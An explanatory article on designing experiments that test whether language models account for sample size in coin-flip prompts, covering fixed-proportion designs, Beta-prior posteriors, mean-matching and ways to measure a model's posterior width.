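# Same proportion, different sample size: testing whether language models track how much evidence a prompt contains

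## What is held fixed, what is varied, and why?

A fixed-proportion design tests whether a language model takes account of how much evidence it has. The experimenter shows the model a series of outcomes, such as coin flips, and varies the number of outcomes while keeping the share of each kind the same. For example, three heads in four flips becomes 30 heads in 40. The share of heads (the sample proportion) stays at 0.75, while the number of flips (the sample size, or n) grows tenfold. A good reasoner should be much more confident that the coin is biased after the 40 flips, because a fair coin gives at least three heads in four flips about 31% of the time, but at least 30 heads in 40 flips only about once in 900 tries.

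That extra assurance need not show in the estimate itself. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper about how groups should pool their opinions, describes two people who both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.3. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in ten. Each then watches ten more tosses, which all land heads. If they simply report the share of heads so far, Ahmed's estimate rises to 40 in 110, or 0.36, and Beatrice's rises to 13 in 20, or 0.65. Someone who had heard only their first estimates could not have predicted this. Following earlier philosophers, the paper uses "valence" for which way an opinion points and how decisively, and "resilience" for the amount of relevant information behind it.

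Bayesian statistics provides a way to calculate how far each of them should move, using two probability distributions over the coin's bias, meaning its long-run chance of heads. The prior describes what a reasoner thinks about the bias before any flips, and the posterior describes what the reasoner should think afterwards. The average of the posterior (the posterior mean) serves as the estimate, and the posterior's spread (the posterior width) measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the reasoner starts out treating every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior mean after k heads in n flips is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 0.67 for 3 heads in 4 flips and 0.74 for 30 in 40. Four tails in a row then lower the first estimate to 0.40 and the second only to 0.67.

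Posterior width measures epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the coin's bias, and observing more flips reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the bias is known exactly. A coin with a known bias of 0.75 still lands tails a quarter of the time, unpredictably. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the difference with a company halfway through a trial of a headache drug on 100 patients. Data from the other 50 patients would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about how well the drug works. To reduce the aleatoric uncertainty, the company would have to learn something new about each patient, such as a genetic predisposition. A prediction for the next patient combines both kinds of uncertainty, so isolating the epistemic part in a language model requires special measurements.

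Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, compared two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and the other holds them in an unknown proportion, with each ball as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half from either urn, but more evidence supports that figure for the first. Keynes therefore separated the balance of the evidence, favourable against unfavourable, from its weight, the total amount of relevant evidence. Metaphorically, he said, probability measures the difference between the two sides and weight measures their sum. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but Keynes held that it always adds weight. He was less sure that weight had much practical importance, and he warned against equating high weight with a small margin of error. Suppose a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, and new evidence leaves only 5, 8 and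 9. The weight has gone up, and the margin of error may have gone up too. (For a reasoner with the flat prior above, this cannot happen with a coin as long as the sample proportion stays the same, because more flips always narrow the posterior.) Peden (2018) points out that some writers use "weight of evidence" for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and that lawyers typically use it for the balance, which Keynes distinguished from weight.

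### From coins to prompts

A language model takes in a piece of text, the prompt, as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training fixes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. These are unrelated to Keynes's weight. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights but can still change the predictions, which researchers call in-context learning. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, used prompts that open with "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and then list outcomes. They took the probabilities the model assigned to "heads" and "tails" as the continuation and rescaled them to add up to one. The rescaled probability of heads is the model's next-flip probability.

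A minimal prompt for a coin test might look like this:

```
A coin may be biased. Its flips so far, in order:
heads, tails, heads, heads
Next flip:
```

The large-sample version has 40 outcomes on the second line, 30 of them heads, in shuffled order. The same idea carries over to labelled examples, where each line pairs a description with a label:

```
Leaf: round, smooth. Name: dax
Leaf: round, smooth. Name: dax
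Leaf: round, smooth. Name: wug
Leaf: round, smooth. Name: dax
Leaf: round, smooth. Name:
```

The leaf descriptions are all identical so that the 3-to-1 ratio of labels is the only evidence. If the descriptions varied with the names, a model could infer the name from the description. The names are nonsense words to keep the model from relying on what it learned about real plants in training.

The wording also determines what counts as a good answer. A bare string of flips leaves open the possibility that the coin changes over time, in which case recent flips should count for more than early ones. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by opening its coin prompts with a statement that the probability of heads is unknown but fixed and that the tosses are independent. The flips are then exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and a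 reasoner needs only the numbers of heads and tails.

### Why the estimate has to stay still

Suppose an experimenter compares a prompt reporting 2 heads in 4 flips with one reporting 36 in 40, and finds that the model resists contrary evidence more strongly after the second. The second prompt has a larger sample, but it also has a higher share of heads, 0.9 instead of 0.5. A model that tracked only the share of heads would also treat the two prompts differently. The experimenter therefore can't tell whether the model responded to the 36 extra flips or only to the higher share of heads.

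An ideal reasoner's posterior width depends on the estimated proportion as well as on the sample size. After the same number of flips, the posterior is narrower for a coin that seems to land heads nine times in ten than for one that seems fair. If both the proportion and the sample size changed between prompts, even a perfect measurement of the model's uncertainty would not show which of them caused a difference.

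Because the estimate is fixed, a model that responds only to the share of heads will behave the same at every sample size. Any change in its behaviour must come from the amount of evidence or from something that grows with it, most obviously prompt length.

But the experimenter then has to measure a behaviour that depends on sample size. Li and colleagues give the example of one head in two tosses against 20 in 40. A reasoner with a flat prior predicts heads with probability 0.5 in both cases, so an unchanged next-flip probability is correct, but a model that ignored sample size would also produce it. The two cases differ only after further tosses. One more head raises the small-sample estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 and the large-sample estimate to about 0.51.

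### Fixed bias, fixed proportion, fixed estimate

"Holding the coin constant" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. The table compares them, with estimates for the flat prior.

| What the experimenter fixes | Small sample | Large sample | Sample proportion | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bias, at 0.75 | 4 flips, anywhere from 0 to 4 heads | 40 flips, mostly 25 to 35 heads | varies from draw to draw | varies from draw to draw |
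| Sample proportion, at 0.75 | 3 heads in 4 | 30 heads in 40 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.67 and 0.74 |
| Estimate, at 0.75 | 5 heads in 6 | 29 heads in 38 | 0.83 and 0.76 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The true bias is the easiest thing to hold fixed. A computer simulates a coin with a bias of, say, 0.75, and the resulting flips go into the prompt. Gupta and colleagues used random draws of this kind, as did Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) in *BayesBench*, which tests how models revise their predictions as evidence comes in. For their coin test, they drew 100 flips at each of three biases (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) and asked the model to predict the next flip after each partial history.

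Random flips of a coin with a 75% chance of heads do not reliably give 75% heads. Four flips give exactly three heads only about 42% of the time, and 40 flips give exactly 30 heads about 14% of the time. The proportion of heads also varies more in small samples, with a standard deviation of 0.22 at four flips and 0.07 at 40. Nearly a third of the four-flip prompts would contain only heads, compared with almost none of the 40-flip prompts.

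Averaging over many draws only partly fixes this. The average proportion settles at 0.75 for both sample sizes, but the short prompts still include far more extreme proportions. If a model exaggerates lopsided evidence, as Samanta and colleagues report that larger models often do, its average answer could differ between short and long prompts for reasons unrelated to the amount of evidence. This matters when isolating the effect of n, but it isn't a flaw in their experiment, which compares each prediction with the Bayesian estimate for the flips the model actually saw.

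The experimenter fixes the sample proportion by choosing the number of heads directly and randomising only their order. Li and colleagues do this in one of their tests, where the records include 12 heads in 16 tosses and 48 in 64. This keeps the observed proportion identical across sample sizes, but it limits which sizes are possible, since a proportion of 75% needs a multiple of four tosses.

Even so, the estimate shifts slightly with sample size. The flat prior has a mean of 0.5 and carries more weight when there are few flips, so the posterior mean is 0.67 after 3 in 4 and 0.74 after 30 in 40. A model whose next-flip probability rises by 0.07 between those two prompts may be responding correctly, so it would be a mistake to read the rise as overconfidence or as a failure to detect that the ratio is unchanged.

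Mean-matching removes the drift by adjusting the proportion so that the posterior mean stays the same as n grows. Under a flat prior, 5 heads in 6 flips and 29 in 38 both give exactly 0.75. This calculation assumes a prior, but the experimenter can't choose the model's. Gupta and colleagues used 50 different wordings to ask for a coin flip with no earlier outcomes in the prompt, and every model they tested leaned towards heads. Counts that give equal posterior means under a flat prior may well give unequal ones for a model whose prior favours heads.

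The alternative is to match prompts on the model's own estimate. Li and colleagues ask the model for its estimate and then compare prompts whose answers agree to within 0.02. They use this to compare a written-out record of 64 tosses with a one-line summary of the same number, so they vary the form of the evidence and hold its amount fixed. The same selection could be applied across sample sizes, but the sample proportion would then be free to vary.

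With the share held at 75%, the ideal estimate rises by only about 0.01 between 40 flips and 400, so a design that fixes the proportion and avoids very small samples nearly fixes the estimate too. At a 50% share, the ideal estimate is exactly 0.5 at every sample size for any prior that favours neither side. Uneven proportions are still needed to catch a model that answers 0.5 to every question about a coin without using the flips, because that answer would be correct whenever the split is even.

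## What should an ideal Bayesian reasoner do?

The most convenient priors for a coin are the Beta distributions, which spread probability over every bias from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has two positive parameters that set its shape, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, while Beta(3, 1) favours heads, with a mean of 0.75.

Beta priors are convenient because updating them only takes addition. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the height of the Beta(a, b) curve at θ is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1). The coin produces any particular sequence of k heads and n − k tails with probability θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Each head adds one to a and each tail adds one to b, so a + b works like the size of an imaginary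 earlier sample.

Falck and colleagues draw on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that justifies assuming the reasoner has a prior over a single hidden number. Anyone who treats the flips as exchangeable, however long the series, predicts as if the coin had a fixed but unknown bias and they had some prior over it. The theorem doesn't require that prior to be a Beta distribution.

In a fixed-proportion design the number of heads is the sample proportion r times n. Putting rn in place of k gives:

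```
Posterior:  Beta(a + rn, b + (1 - r)n)
Mean:       m = (a + rn) / (a + b + n)
Variance:   m(1 - m) / (a + b + n + 1)
```

The mean is a weighted average of the prior mean (weight a + b) and the sample proportion r (weight n). As n grows, the mean approaches r, so the variance's numerator settles near r(1 − r) while its denominator keeps growing. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, therefore approaches √(r(1 − r)/n), so halving it takes about four times as many flips.

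The square root appears because chance deviations in independent flips partly cancel. In n flips, the number of heads typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √n. Dividing by n shows that the share of heads typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Falck and colleagues note that a squared error proportional to 1/n is the best any method can guarantee in problems of this kind.

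With 75% heads, the two priors give these results:

| Flips | Heads | Mean from Beta(1, 1) | Standard deviation from Beta(1, 1) | Mean from Beta(3, 1) | Standard deviation from Beta(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.750 | 0.144 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.738 | 0.067 | 0.750 | 0.065 |
| 400 | 300 | 0.749 | 0.022 | 0.750 | 0.022 |

When the sample is already large, ten times as many flips should divide the standard deviation by about √10, or 3.16. The factor is smaller in short prompts because the prior's imaginary flips make up a large part of the total. Between 4 and 40 flips, the standard deviation falls by a factor of 2.7 under the flat prior and 2.2 under Beta(3, 1), so an experimenter who expected 3.16 would mark an ideal reasoner as wrong.

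The posterior mean can also drift much more than it does under a flat prior. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook *Bayes Rules!*, estimates what share of films pass the Bechdel test, which requires at least two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. Three analysts start from the same optimistic prior, Beta(14, 1), with a mean of 0.93. One sees 6 passes in 13 films, another sees 29 in 63, and the third sees 46 in 99, all about 46%. Their posterior means are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.53. The prior has slightly more weight than the data with 13 films, but only 13% of the weight with 99.

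The optimist's posterior width is even stranger, because the smallest sample makes the reasoner less certain. The standard deviation is 0.062 before any films, and the formula above gives 0.084 after 13 films, 0.056 after 63 and 0.047 after 99. Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior variance* that unexpected data can increase the variance in the Beta model, even though the effective sample size, a + b + n, always goes up. After 13 films, m(1 − m) has more than tripled because the mean has moved from 0.93 towards 0.5, while the denominator of the variance formula has less than doubled.

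Cook also states that a single flip always narrows the posterior if the reasoner's odds against the observed outcome were no more than 2 to 1. Someone with a flat prior who has seen four heads in a row puts the odds against tails at 5 to 1. If the next flip lands tails, the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.141 to 0.160. A model's uncertainty can therefore rise from one flip to the next without the model making a mistake.

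### Choosing a proportion that keeps the mean still

The posterior mean m is the same at every sample size if the sample proportion r equals the prior mean, a/(a + b). The posterior mean is a weighted average of these two numbers, so when they are equal, changing their weights has no effect on it. With m constant, only the denominator of the variance formula changes, so the posterior narrows as n increases. This is the simplest form of mean-matching. It requires 50% heads for a flat prior and 75% for Beta(3, 1), as in the right-hand columns of the table.

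To hold the posterior mean at some other value m, the experimenter needs m(a + b + n) − a heads in n flips. For a flat prior and a mean of 0.75, this is 0.75n + 0.5 heads, which gives the earlier pair of 5 heads in 6 flips and 29 in 38.

For a language model, the experimenter has to measure the prior mean. Samanta and colleagues note that a Bayesian's probability of heads on the next flip equals the posterior mean, so before any flips it equals the prior mean. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 before any flips, which is plausible given the lean towards heads that Gupta and colleagues measured. The matched proportion is then 70%, and suitable prompts would report 7 heads in 10 flips and 70 in 100. The experimenter should measure the prior mean with the same wording as the test, since different wording may produce a different prior.

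An even split would pull such a model's estimate down towards 0.5. If its prior were Beta(7, 3), the ideal estimate would fall from 0.7 to 0.64 after 2 heads in 4, 0.54 after 20 in 40 and 0.50 after 200 in 400. These estimates are correct for that prior, but someone who assumed a flat prior would expect 0.5 at every sample size.

Mean-matching requires only the ratio of a to b, which is all that a single starting probability determines about the prior. The ideal width also depends on a + b. Beta(0.7, 0.3) and Beta(70, 30) both have a mean of 0.7, but after 7 heads in 10 flips their standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.04. One way to estimate a + b is to show the model flips whose proportion of heads differs from the prior mean and measure how far its estimate moves. If 5 heads in 10 flips move the estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, halfway to the sample proportion, the prior has the same weight as the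 ten flips, so a + b is 10. This assumes that the model updates correctly from a Beta prior, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

More flips reduce the prior's influence, but how many are enough depends on the measurement. Working with 50 observations, Falck and colleagues replaced their flat reference prior with the very lopsided Beta(1, 11). One of their tests checks whether a model's average prediction stays steady as it generates further outcomes, and the change of prior moved that test's range of acceptable results by only about 0.0001. The estimated probability of heads is far more sensitive, since after 25 heads in 50 flips it is 0.50 under the flat prior and 0.42 under Beta(1, 11).

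### Deciding between two named coins

Suppose the prompt says instead that someone is flipping one of two coins, with biases of 0.6 and 0.4, and that each is equally likely. Now the reasoner has to decide which coin it is. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. A head and a tail cancel, so only the surplus of heads matters:

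```
log-odds = (heads - tails) × ln 1.5
```

With 3 heads in 4 flips, the surplus is 2, the odds are 2.25 to 1, and the probability of the 0.6 coin is 0.69. With 30 heads in 40 flips, the surplus is 20 and the probability is 0.9997. For a fixed proportion r of heads in n flips, the surplus is (2r − 1)n, so the log-odds increase linearly with n.

*Belief updating beyond the two-state setting* compares people's judgements with the Bayesian answer. It expresses the log-odds as a product of three quantities: the sample size, the surplus as a share of the sample, and how strongly a single observation favours one possibility. A larger sample can therefore exactly offset a weaker proportion. For example, 21 heads in 40 flips supports the 0.6 coin as much as 3 heads in 4 does, because the surplus of heads over tails is 2 in both cases.

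The correct answers differ greatly depending on what the prompt asks and what it says about the coin:

| Quantity | 3 heads in 4 | 30 in 40 | 300 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the 0.6 coin over the 0.4 coin | 0.81 | 8.1 | 81 |
| Probability of the 0.6 coin | 0.69 | 0.9997 | almost exactly 1 |
| Next-flip probability, coin is 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Next-flip probability, unknown bias and flat prior | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

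The log-odds have no upper limit, while an estimate of an unknown bias levels off at the sample proportion. The next-flip probability in the two-coin case also levels off, at 0.6, because even a reasoner who is certain which coin it is can't be sure of the next flip. An experimenter who wants a large effect of sample size should therefore ask which coin it is.

The proportion also needs care. An even split gives a surplus of zero, so the answer stays at 0.5 however many flips there are. A share of 75% heads is a problem because neither coin produces it reliably. The 0.6 coin should give about 240 heads in 400 flips, and 300 is six standard deviations above that. A reasoner who accepts the prompt's two options is still almost certain of the 0.6 coin, but one who has any doubt about them should start to consider other biases.

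*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) models in-context learning as a posterior over a finite set of tasks, which converges on the task that makes the examples most probable. A model might similarly treat a coin prompt as a choice among a few familiar kinds of coin, and its estimate could then move in ways that no Beta prior would produce.

Mean-matching, for instance, can fail because a sample whose proportion of heads equals the prior mean can still change the estimate. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, so the prior mean is 0.7. Seeing 7 heads in 10 flips lowers the estimate to 0.63, and seeing 70 in 100 lowers it to 0.50, because a fair coin is more likely than the 0.9 coin to produce 70% heads.

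A more natural prior gives even odds to the coin being exactly fair and to its having an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. After 3 heads in 4 flips, the probability that the coin is fair is 0.56 and the estimated probability of heads is 0.57. After 30 heads in 40, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 0.03 and the estimate rises to 0.73. This correct rise of about 0.16 is more than twice the rise under a flat prior, so an experimenter should check how a model's estimate moves before attributing the movement to faulty updating.

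### Counting each flip as a fraction of one

A reasoner might also update in the right direction but by too little. Statisticians describe this with a fractional posterior, also called a tempered posterior. The reasoner raises the likelihood (the probability of the data for each possible bias) to a power f between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior (*Bayesian fractional posteriors*, 2016). For a coin, the result is Beta(a + frn, b + f(1 − r)n), the same posterior that ordinary updating gives for fn flips instead of n.

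With a flat prior and 75% heads, the posterior standard deviations at 4, 40 and 400 flips are 0.217, 0.093 and 0.030 for f = 0.5, and 0.178, 0.067 and 0.022 with full counting. The fractional posterior is wider by a factor that approaches √2, but it narrows at the same rate. L'Huillier, Travis and colleagues (2023), in *Semiparametric Inference Using Fractional Posteriors*, derive the general rule that in large samples the fractional posterior is 1/√f times as wide as the full posterior and has the same centre. They begin with the average of normally distributed measurements and prove that the rule extends to much more complicated statistical models.

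On a log-log plot of uncertainty against the number of flips, full and fractional counting give nearly parallel lines in large samples, both with a slope of about −1/2. The slope shows how fast uncertainty falls as flips are added, and the height reflects how much each flip counts. Falck and colleagues include two fractional posteriors among their reference curves for this reason. A language model that doesn't match the standard posterior could still pass the weaker test of whether its uncertainty falls at the right rate.

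Next-flip probabilities alone are not enough to determine f. The fractional estimate is (a + fk)/(a + b + fn). Dividing the top and bottom by f gives the estimate of a reasoner who counts every flip fully but starts from the stronger prior Beta(a/f, b/f). For example, a reasoner who starts from a flat prior and half-counts each flip gives the same next-flip probability after any series as one who starts from Beta(2, 2) and counts fully. After 3 heads in 4 flips, both give 0.625. They differ only in how uncertain they are about the coin's bias, with standard deviations of 0.217 and 0.161 respectively.

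The two-coin question can separate them because the prompt gives both biases, leaving no prior over other values. Half-counting halves the log-odds, so 30 heads in 40 give a probability of 0.983 instead of 0.9997. Favouring one coin from the start would add a constant to the log-odds without changing how fast they grow with n.

### When the flips depend on each other

Giving observations less than full weight is sometimes better. In *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations*, Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2021) consider a researcher who sees a small chance, shrinking as the sample grows, that the assumed statistical model is wrong. In large samples, weighting each observation by some fraction α below one brings the researcher's posterior closer on average to the true one than full weight does. The best α is smaller when the possible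 error is worse.

One such error is to treat dependent flips as independent. A coin might land heads 75% of the time overall but tend to repeat itself, with an 87.5% chance of heads after a head and 37.5% after a tail. Neighbouring flips then have a correlation of 0.5. Over a long series, the share of heads varies as much as it would with a third as many independent flips, so 40 flips count as about 13 independent ones. The ideal posterior is about 1.7 times as wide as in the table, though it still narrows as 1/√n. The order of the flips also matters, because the number of switches between heads and tails shows how strongly the coin repeats itself. Exact copies of one flip are the extreme case, since they add no information about the bias.

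With other kinds of dependence, uncertainty eventually stops narrowing as flips are added. Suppose the flips come from four coins drawn from a large bag, and the question is about the average bias of all the coins in the bag. Going from ten flips per coin to a hundred makes the estimates for those four coins much more precise but adds little information about the others. If biases in the bag have a standard deviation of 0.2, uncertainty about the average levels off at about 0.2/√4, or 0.1, and narrowing it further requires sampling more coins.

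A similar limit applies if the coin's bias changes over time, because old flips become less relevant. Gupta and colleagues allow for this simply, by multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a discount factor at each new flip. With a factor of 0.9, the total weight never exceeds that of about ten flips, and with 75% heads the standard deviation settles near 0.13. A reasoner who does this should be almost exactly as uncertain after 400 flips as after 40.

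## How can the width of a model's belief be measured?

The next-flip probability is the easiest quantity to read from a language model, but it doesn't show the posterior width. For a Bayesian reasoner it equals the posterior mean, so a wide posterior and a narrow one with the same mean give the same prediction. For example, under a flat prior, 5 heads in 6 flips and 29 in 38 give the same posterior mean, but the standard deviations are 0.144 and 0.068. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their coin test therefore can't recover a model's full posterior. Falck and colleagues also note that one-step predictions can't identify a model's distribution over the bias, but longer sequences of generated outcomes can.

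Entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, has the same problem. For a coin, it depends only on the probability of heads on the next flip, so when that probability is 0.75, entropy is 0.81 bits at any sample size. Entropy falls from 0.92 bits after 3 heads in 4 flips to 0.83 bits after 30 heads in 40, but only because that probability moves further from 0.5.

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) splits this entropy into an aleatoric part, the average entropy that would remain if someone knew the bias, and an epistemic part, the rest. Under a flat prior, the epistemic part is 0.109 bits after 3 heads in 4 and 0.017 bits after 30 in 40. It falls by a factor of more than six, while the total entropy falls by about a tenth. However, calculating the split directly requires the posterior, which the experimenter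 doesn't have.

### The spread of generated flips

One way around this is to let the model continue the series. In a sample path, the model generates further flips one at a time, and each is added to the text before the model predicts the next. Suppose an ideal reasoner with a flat prior does this after 3 heads in 4 flips. If the first generated flip is heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.667 to 0.714, and if it is tails, the probability falls to 0.571. Early flips make later flips more likely to match them, so the share of heads varies widely between paths. After 30 heads in 40, the first generated flip moves the probability only to 0.744 or 0.721, and the share of heads varies less.

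The average prediction should not change. After 3 heads in 4 flips, weighting the two possible new predictions by their probabilities gives 0.667 × 0.714 + 0.333 × 0.571, which is 0.667 again. This is the martingale property, under which the next-flip probability, averaged over paths, stays the same however many flips the model generates. The model learns nothing about the coin from its own output, so that output shouldn't shift its predictions on average. Falck and colleagues call such shifts "introspective hallucinations". Treating the flips as exchangeable guarantees the martingale property but isn't necessary for it.

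If a model with this property generated flips forever, its next-flip probability would settle at a value that differs from path to path. The distribution of these final values is the martingale posterior. For a Bayesian reasoner, it equals the ordinary posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the idea as treating uncertainty about a parameter as uncertainty about unseen, hypothetical data, so nobody has to write down a prior. *TabMGP* (2025) calls the name "somewhat of a misnomer", because predictions that converge can produce such a distribution even if they violate the martingale property. In that case, the distribution's centre may differ from the model's current estimate.

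Real paths have to stop somewhere. Falck and colleagues take the share of heads among the generated flips as each path's estimate of the bias. Their statistic T3 is the interquartile range of these estimates, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

```
T3 = Q75(path estimates) - Q25(path estimates)
```

For a bell-shaped distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations. The observed flips stay in one order within each run, because shuffling them differently for each path would widen the spread if the model is sensitive to order. The reported result is the median of nine runs.

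The spread of short paths also contains sampling noise. Even with a known bias of 0.75, the share of heads in 20 flips has a standard deviation of 0.097. For a model that treats flips as exchangeable, with posterior mean m, posterior variance V and paths of L flips, the two sources add up:

```
Variance of path estimates = V + (m(1 - m) - V) / L
```

With 20-flip paths and a flat prior, the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20 after 3 heads in 4, 0.12 after 30 in 40 and 0.10 after 300 in 400. Between 40 and 400 flips, the posterior narrows by a factor of three, but the standard deviation of the estimates falls by about a sixth. An experimenter who ignored the sampling noise would conclude that the model had nearly stopped learning.

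Falck and colleagues deal with this by making each path half as long as the series in the prompt. The noise then shrinks at the same rate as the posterior, which preserves the slope but makes the spread about √3 times too large. The experimenter could instead solve the formula for V, but this works poorly in large samples. With 200 paths, the measured variance has a chance error of about 10%, which at 400 flips is 0.001, twice the posterior variance.

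Longer paths would have less noise, but they give the model more chances to go wrong. In coin tests with 50 observed flips, Falck and colleagues found that most of the models they tried kept their average prediction steady over 25 generated flips but strayed more often over 100. They also point out that even rare failures accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of going astray at each flip, 18% of 20-flip paths would go astray, and 87% of 200-flip paths.

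Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found nearly the opposite pattern when they had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its average answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then steadied. Starting the sequence with five answers drawn independently from the model removed most of the drift. A coin prompt already contains a run of outcomes in the right format, which might be why short coin paths look steadier. Adding such answers to a coin prompt would be a bad idea because the model could treat them as evidence.

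The sampling settings also matter. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 sharpens the model's probabilities, turning a 0.74 chance of heads into 0.81, so the paths drift even if the model's own predictions are coherent. Chat interfaces cause another problem because they mark the user's text and the model's text differently, which distinguishes observed flips from generated ones. Falck and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 for one flip at a time and moved each into the user's message.

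### The correlation between the next two flips

Two future flips are enough to measure the width in principle. They would be independent for someone who knew the bias. For someone who doesn't, heads on one flip suggests a higher bias and so makes heads on the other more likely. The covariance of the two flips equals the posterior variance, and dividing it by m(1 − m) gives their correlation:

```
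Correlation = 1 / (a + b + n + 1)
            = 1 / (n + 3) under a flat prior
```

This is 0.143 after 4 flips and 0.023 after 40. The proportion of heads doesn't appear in the formula, so the small rise in the posterior mean from 3 heads in 4 flips to 30 in 40 doesn't affect the result.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. If it already knows the distribution of answers, looking doesn't help. If it doesn't, looking should change its prediction, and the size of the change gives the variance. For a coin:

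```
V = p(heads) × [p(heads, given one more heads) - p(heads)]
```

They prove that if a model's predictions of pairs are well calibrated, V matches the average squared error of its predicted probabilities. One of their experiments used ambiguous images, each labeled by more than 50 people. In a harder version with scrambled images, the network they trained on pairs had an average estimated variance of 0.134, and its actual squared error was 0.154. For an ensemble of eight ordinary networks, a common way of estimating epistemic uncertainty, the estimate was 0.014 and the actual error was 0.148. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the same idea to numerical outputs by having a model predict two correlated values for each input.

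A general-purpose language model has not had this training, so the proof doesn't guarantee that its pair correlation is accurate. Johnson and colleagues' own models sometimes produced negative variances, which are impossible for a coherent reasoner, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage such results. A negative estimate is more likely when the coin has a long record. After 30 heads in 40 flips, one more heads should raise the probability of heads by only 0.006, so an error of 0.01 in either prediction could make the estimated variance negative. Comparing the prediction after an extra heads with the prediction after an extra tails is safer, because for an ideal reasoner the two differ by the whole correlation, 0.023.

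The experimenter should read these probabilities directly wherever the model provides them. If the correlation were estimated from sampled pairs instead, it would take about 7,400 pairs just to put a correlation of 0.023 two standard errors above zero.

A model might also tend to predict that flips repeat or alternate, which would make neighbouring flips correlated for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about the bias. Falck and colleagues give a version of the covariance formula for flips any distance apart. In an exchangeable series, the correlation is the same at every distance, so a correlation that vanishes once several flips separate the pair must come from this tendency.

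### One contradicting flip

A simpler test adds one tails to the end of a mostly-heads series and records how far the probability of heads falls. Under a flat prior, it falls by 0.095 after 3 heads in 4 (from 0.667 to 0.571) and by 0.017 after 30 in 40 (from 0.738 to 0.721). The experimenter needs only two prompts and no generated text. Adding tails works better than adding heads because the less expected outcome moves the estimate further.

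The fall is the pair correlation multiplied by the posterior mean. If both tests show the same narrowing, the findings aren't independent, because both depend on how one extra flip changes the prediction.

The experimenter can convert the fall into a width without assuming a Beta prior. For any model that treats flips as exchangeable:

```
V = (1 - m) × fall after an extra tails
V = m × rise after an extra heads
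```

After 30 heads in 40 flips, both lines give a variance of 0.0045, or a standard deviation of 0.067. If the two lines disagree for a real model, its predictions violate the martingale property at the first step, and no single posterior can account for them.

Extra weight on recent flips also distorts this test. If the kind of discount factor that Gupta and colleagues fitted were set at 0.9, the fall after 30 heads in 40 would be about 0.06 instead of 0.017. The model might be treating the coin as one that changes over time, which would justify the larger fall, or it might be giving too much weight to the end of the prompt. Moving the extra tails elsewhere in the series would help show whether position matters. A run of several tails would produce a larger effect, but it would also be stronger evidence that the coin had changed.

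*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an experiment could remove. An extra coin flip is a very small experiment of this kind. Jayasekera and colleagues use larger ones. They add imagined observations to the prompt, fill in outcomes from the model's own predictions and measure how much the average entropy of the target prediction falls. For a coherent model, this fall can't exceed the true epistemic uncertainty, so it gives a lower bound. After 3 heads in 4 flips, one imagined flip recovers only 0.014 of the 0.109 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while 40 would recover more than 80%.

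Their method is an alternative to generating long paths, which they criticise because it takes a lot of computation and the results have doubtful meaning without exchangeability. Their own method also needs exchangeability, so they average the model's predictions over shuffled orders of the examples to approximate it.

### Asking for an interval or a confidence rating

The experimenter can also ask the model for a range that contains the coin's long-run share of heads with 90% probability. Under a flat prior, the central 90% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.92 after 3 heads in 4 flips, and from 0.62 to 0.84 after 30 heads in 40 flips.

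A confidence rating from 0 to 100 is harder to judge because no particular rating is correct for a given posterior, so the experimenter can check only whether ratings rise with sample size. Asking for the probability that the coin favours heads avoids this problem because the correct answers are known: 0.81 for the smaller sample and 0.999 for the larger.

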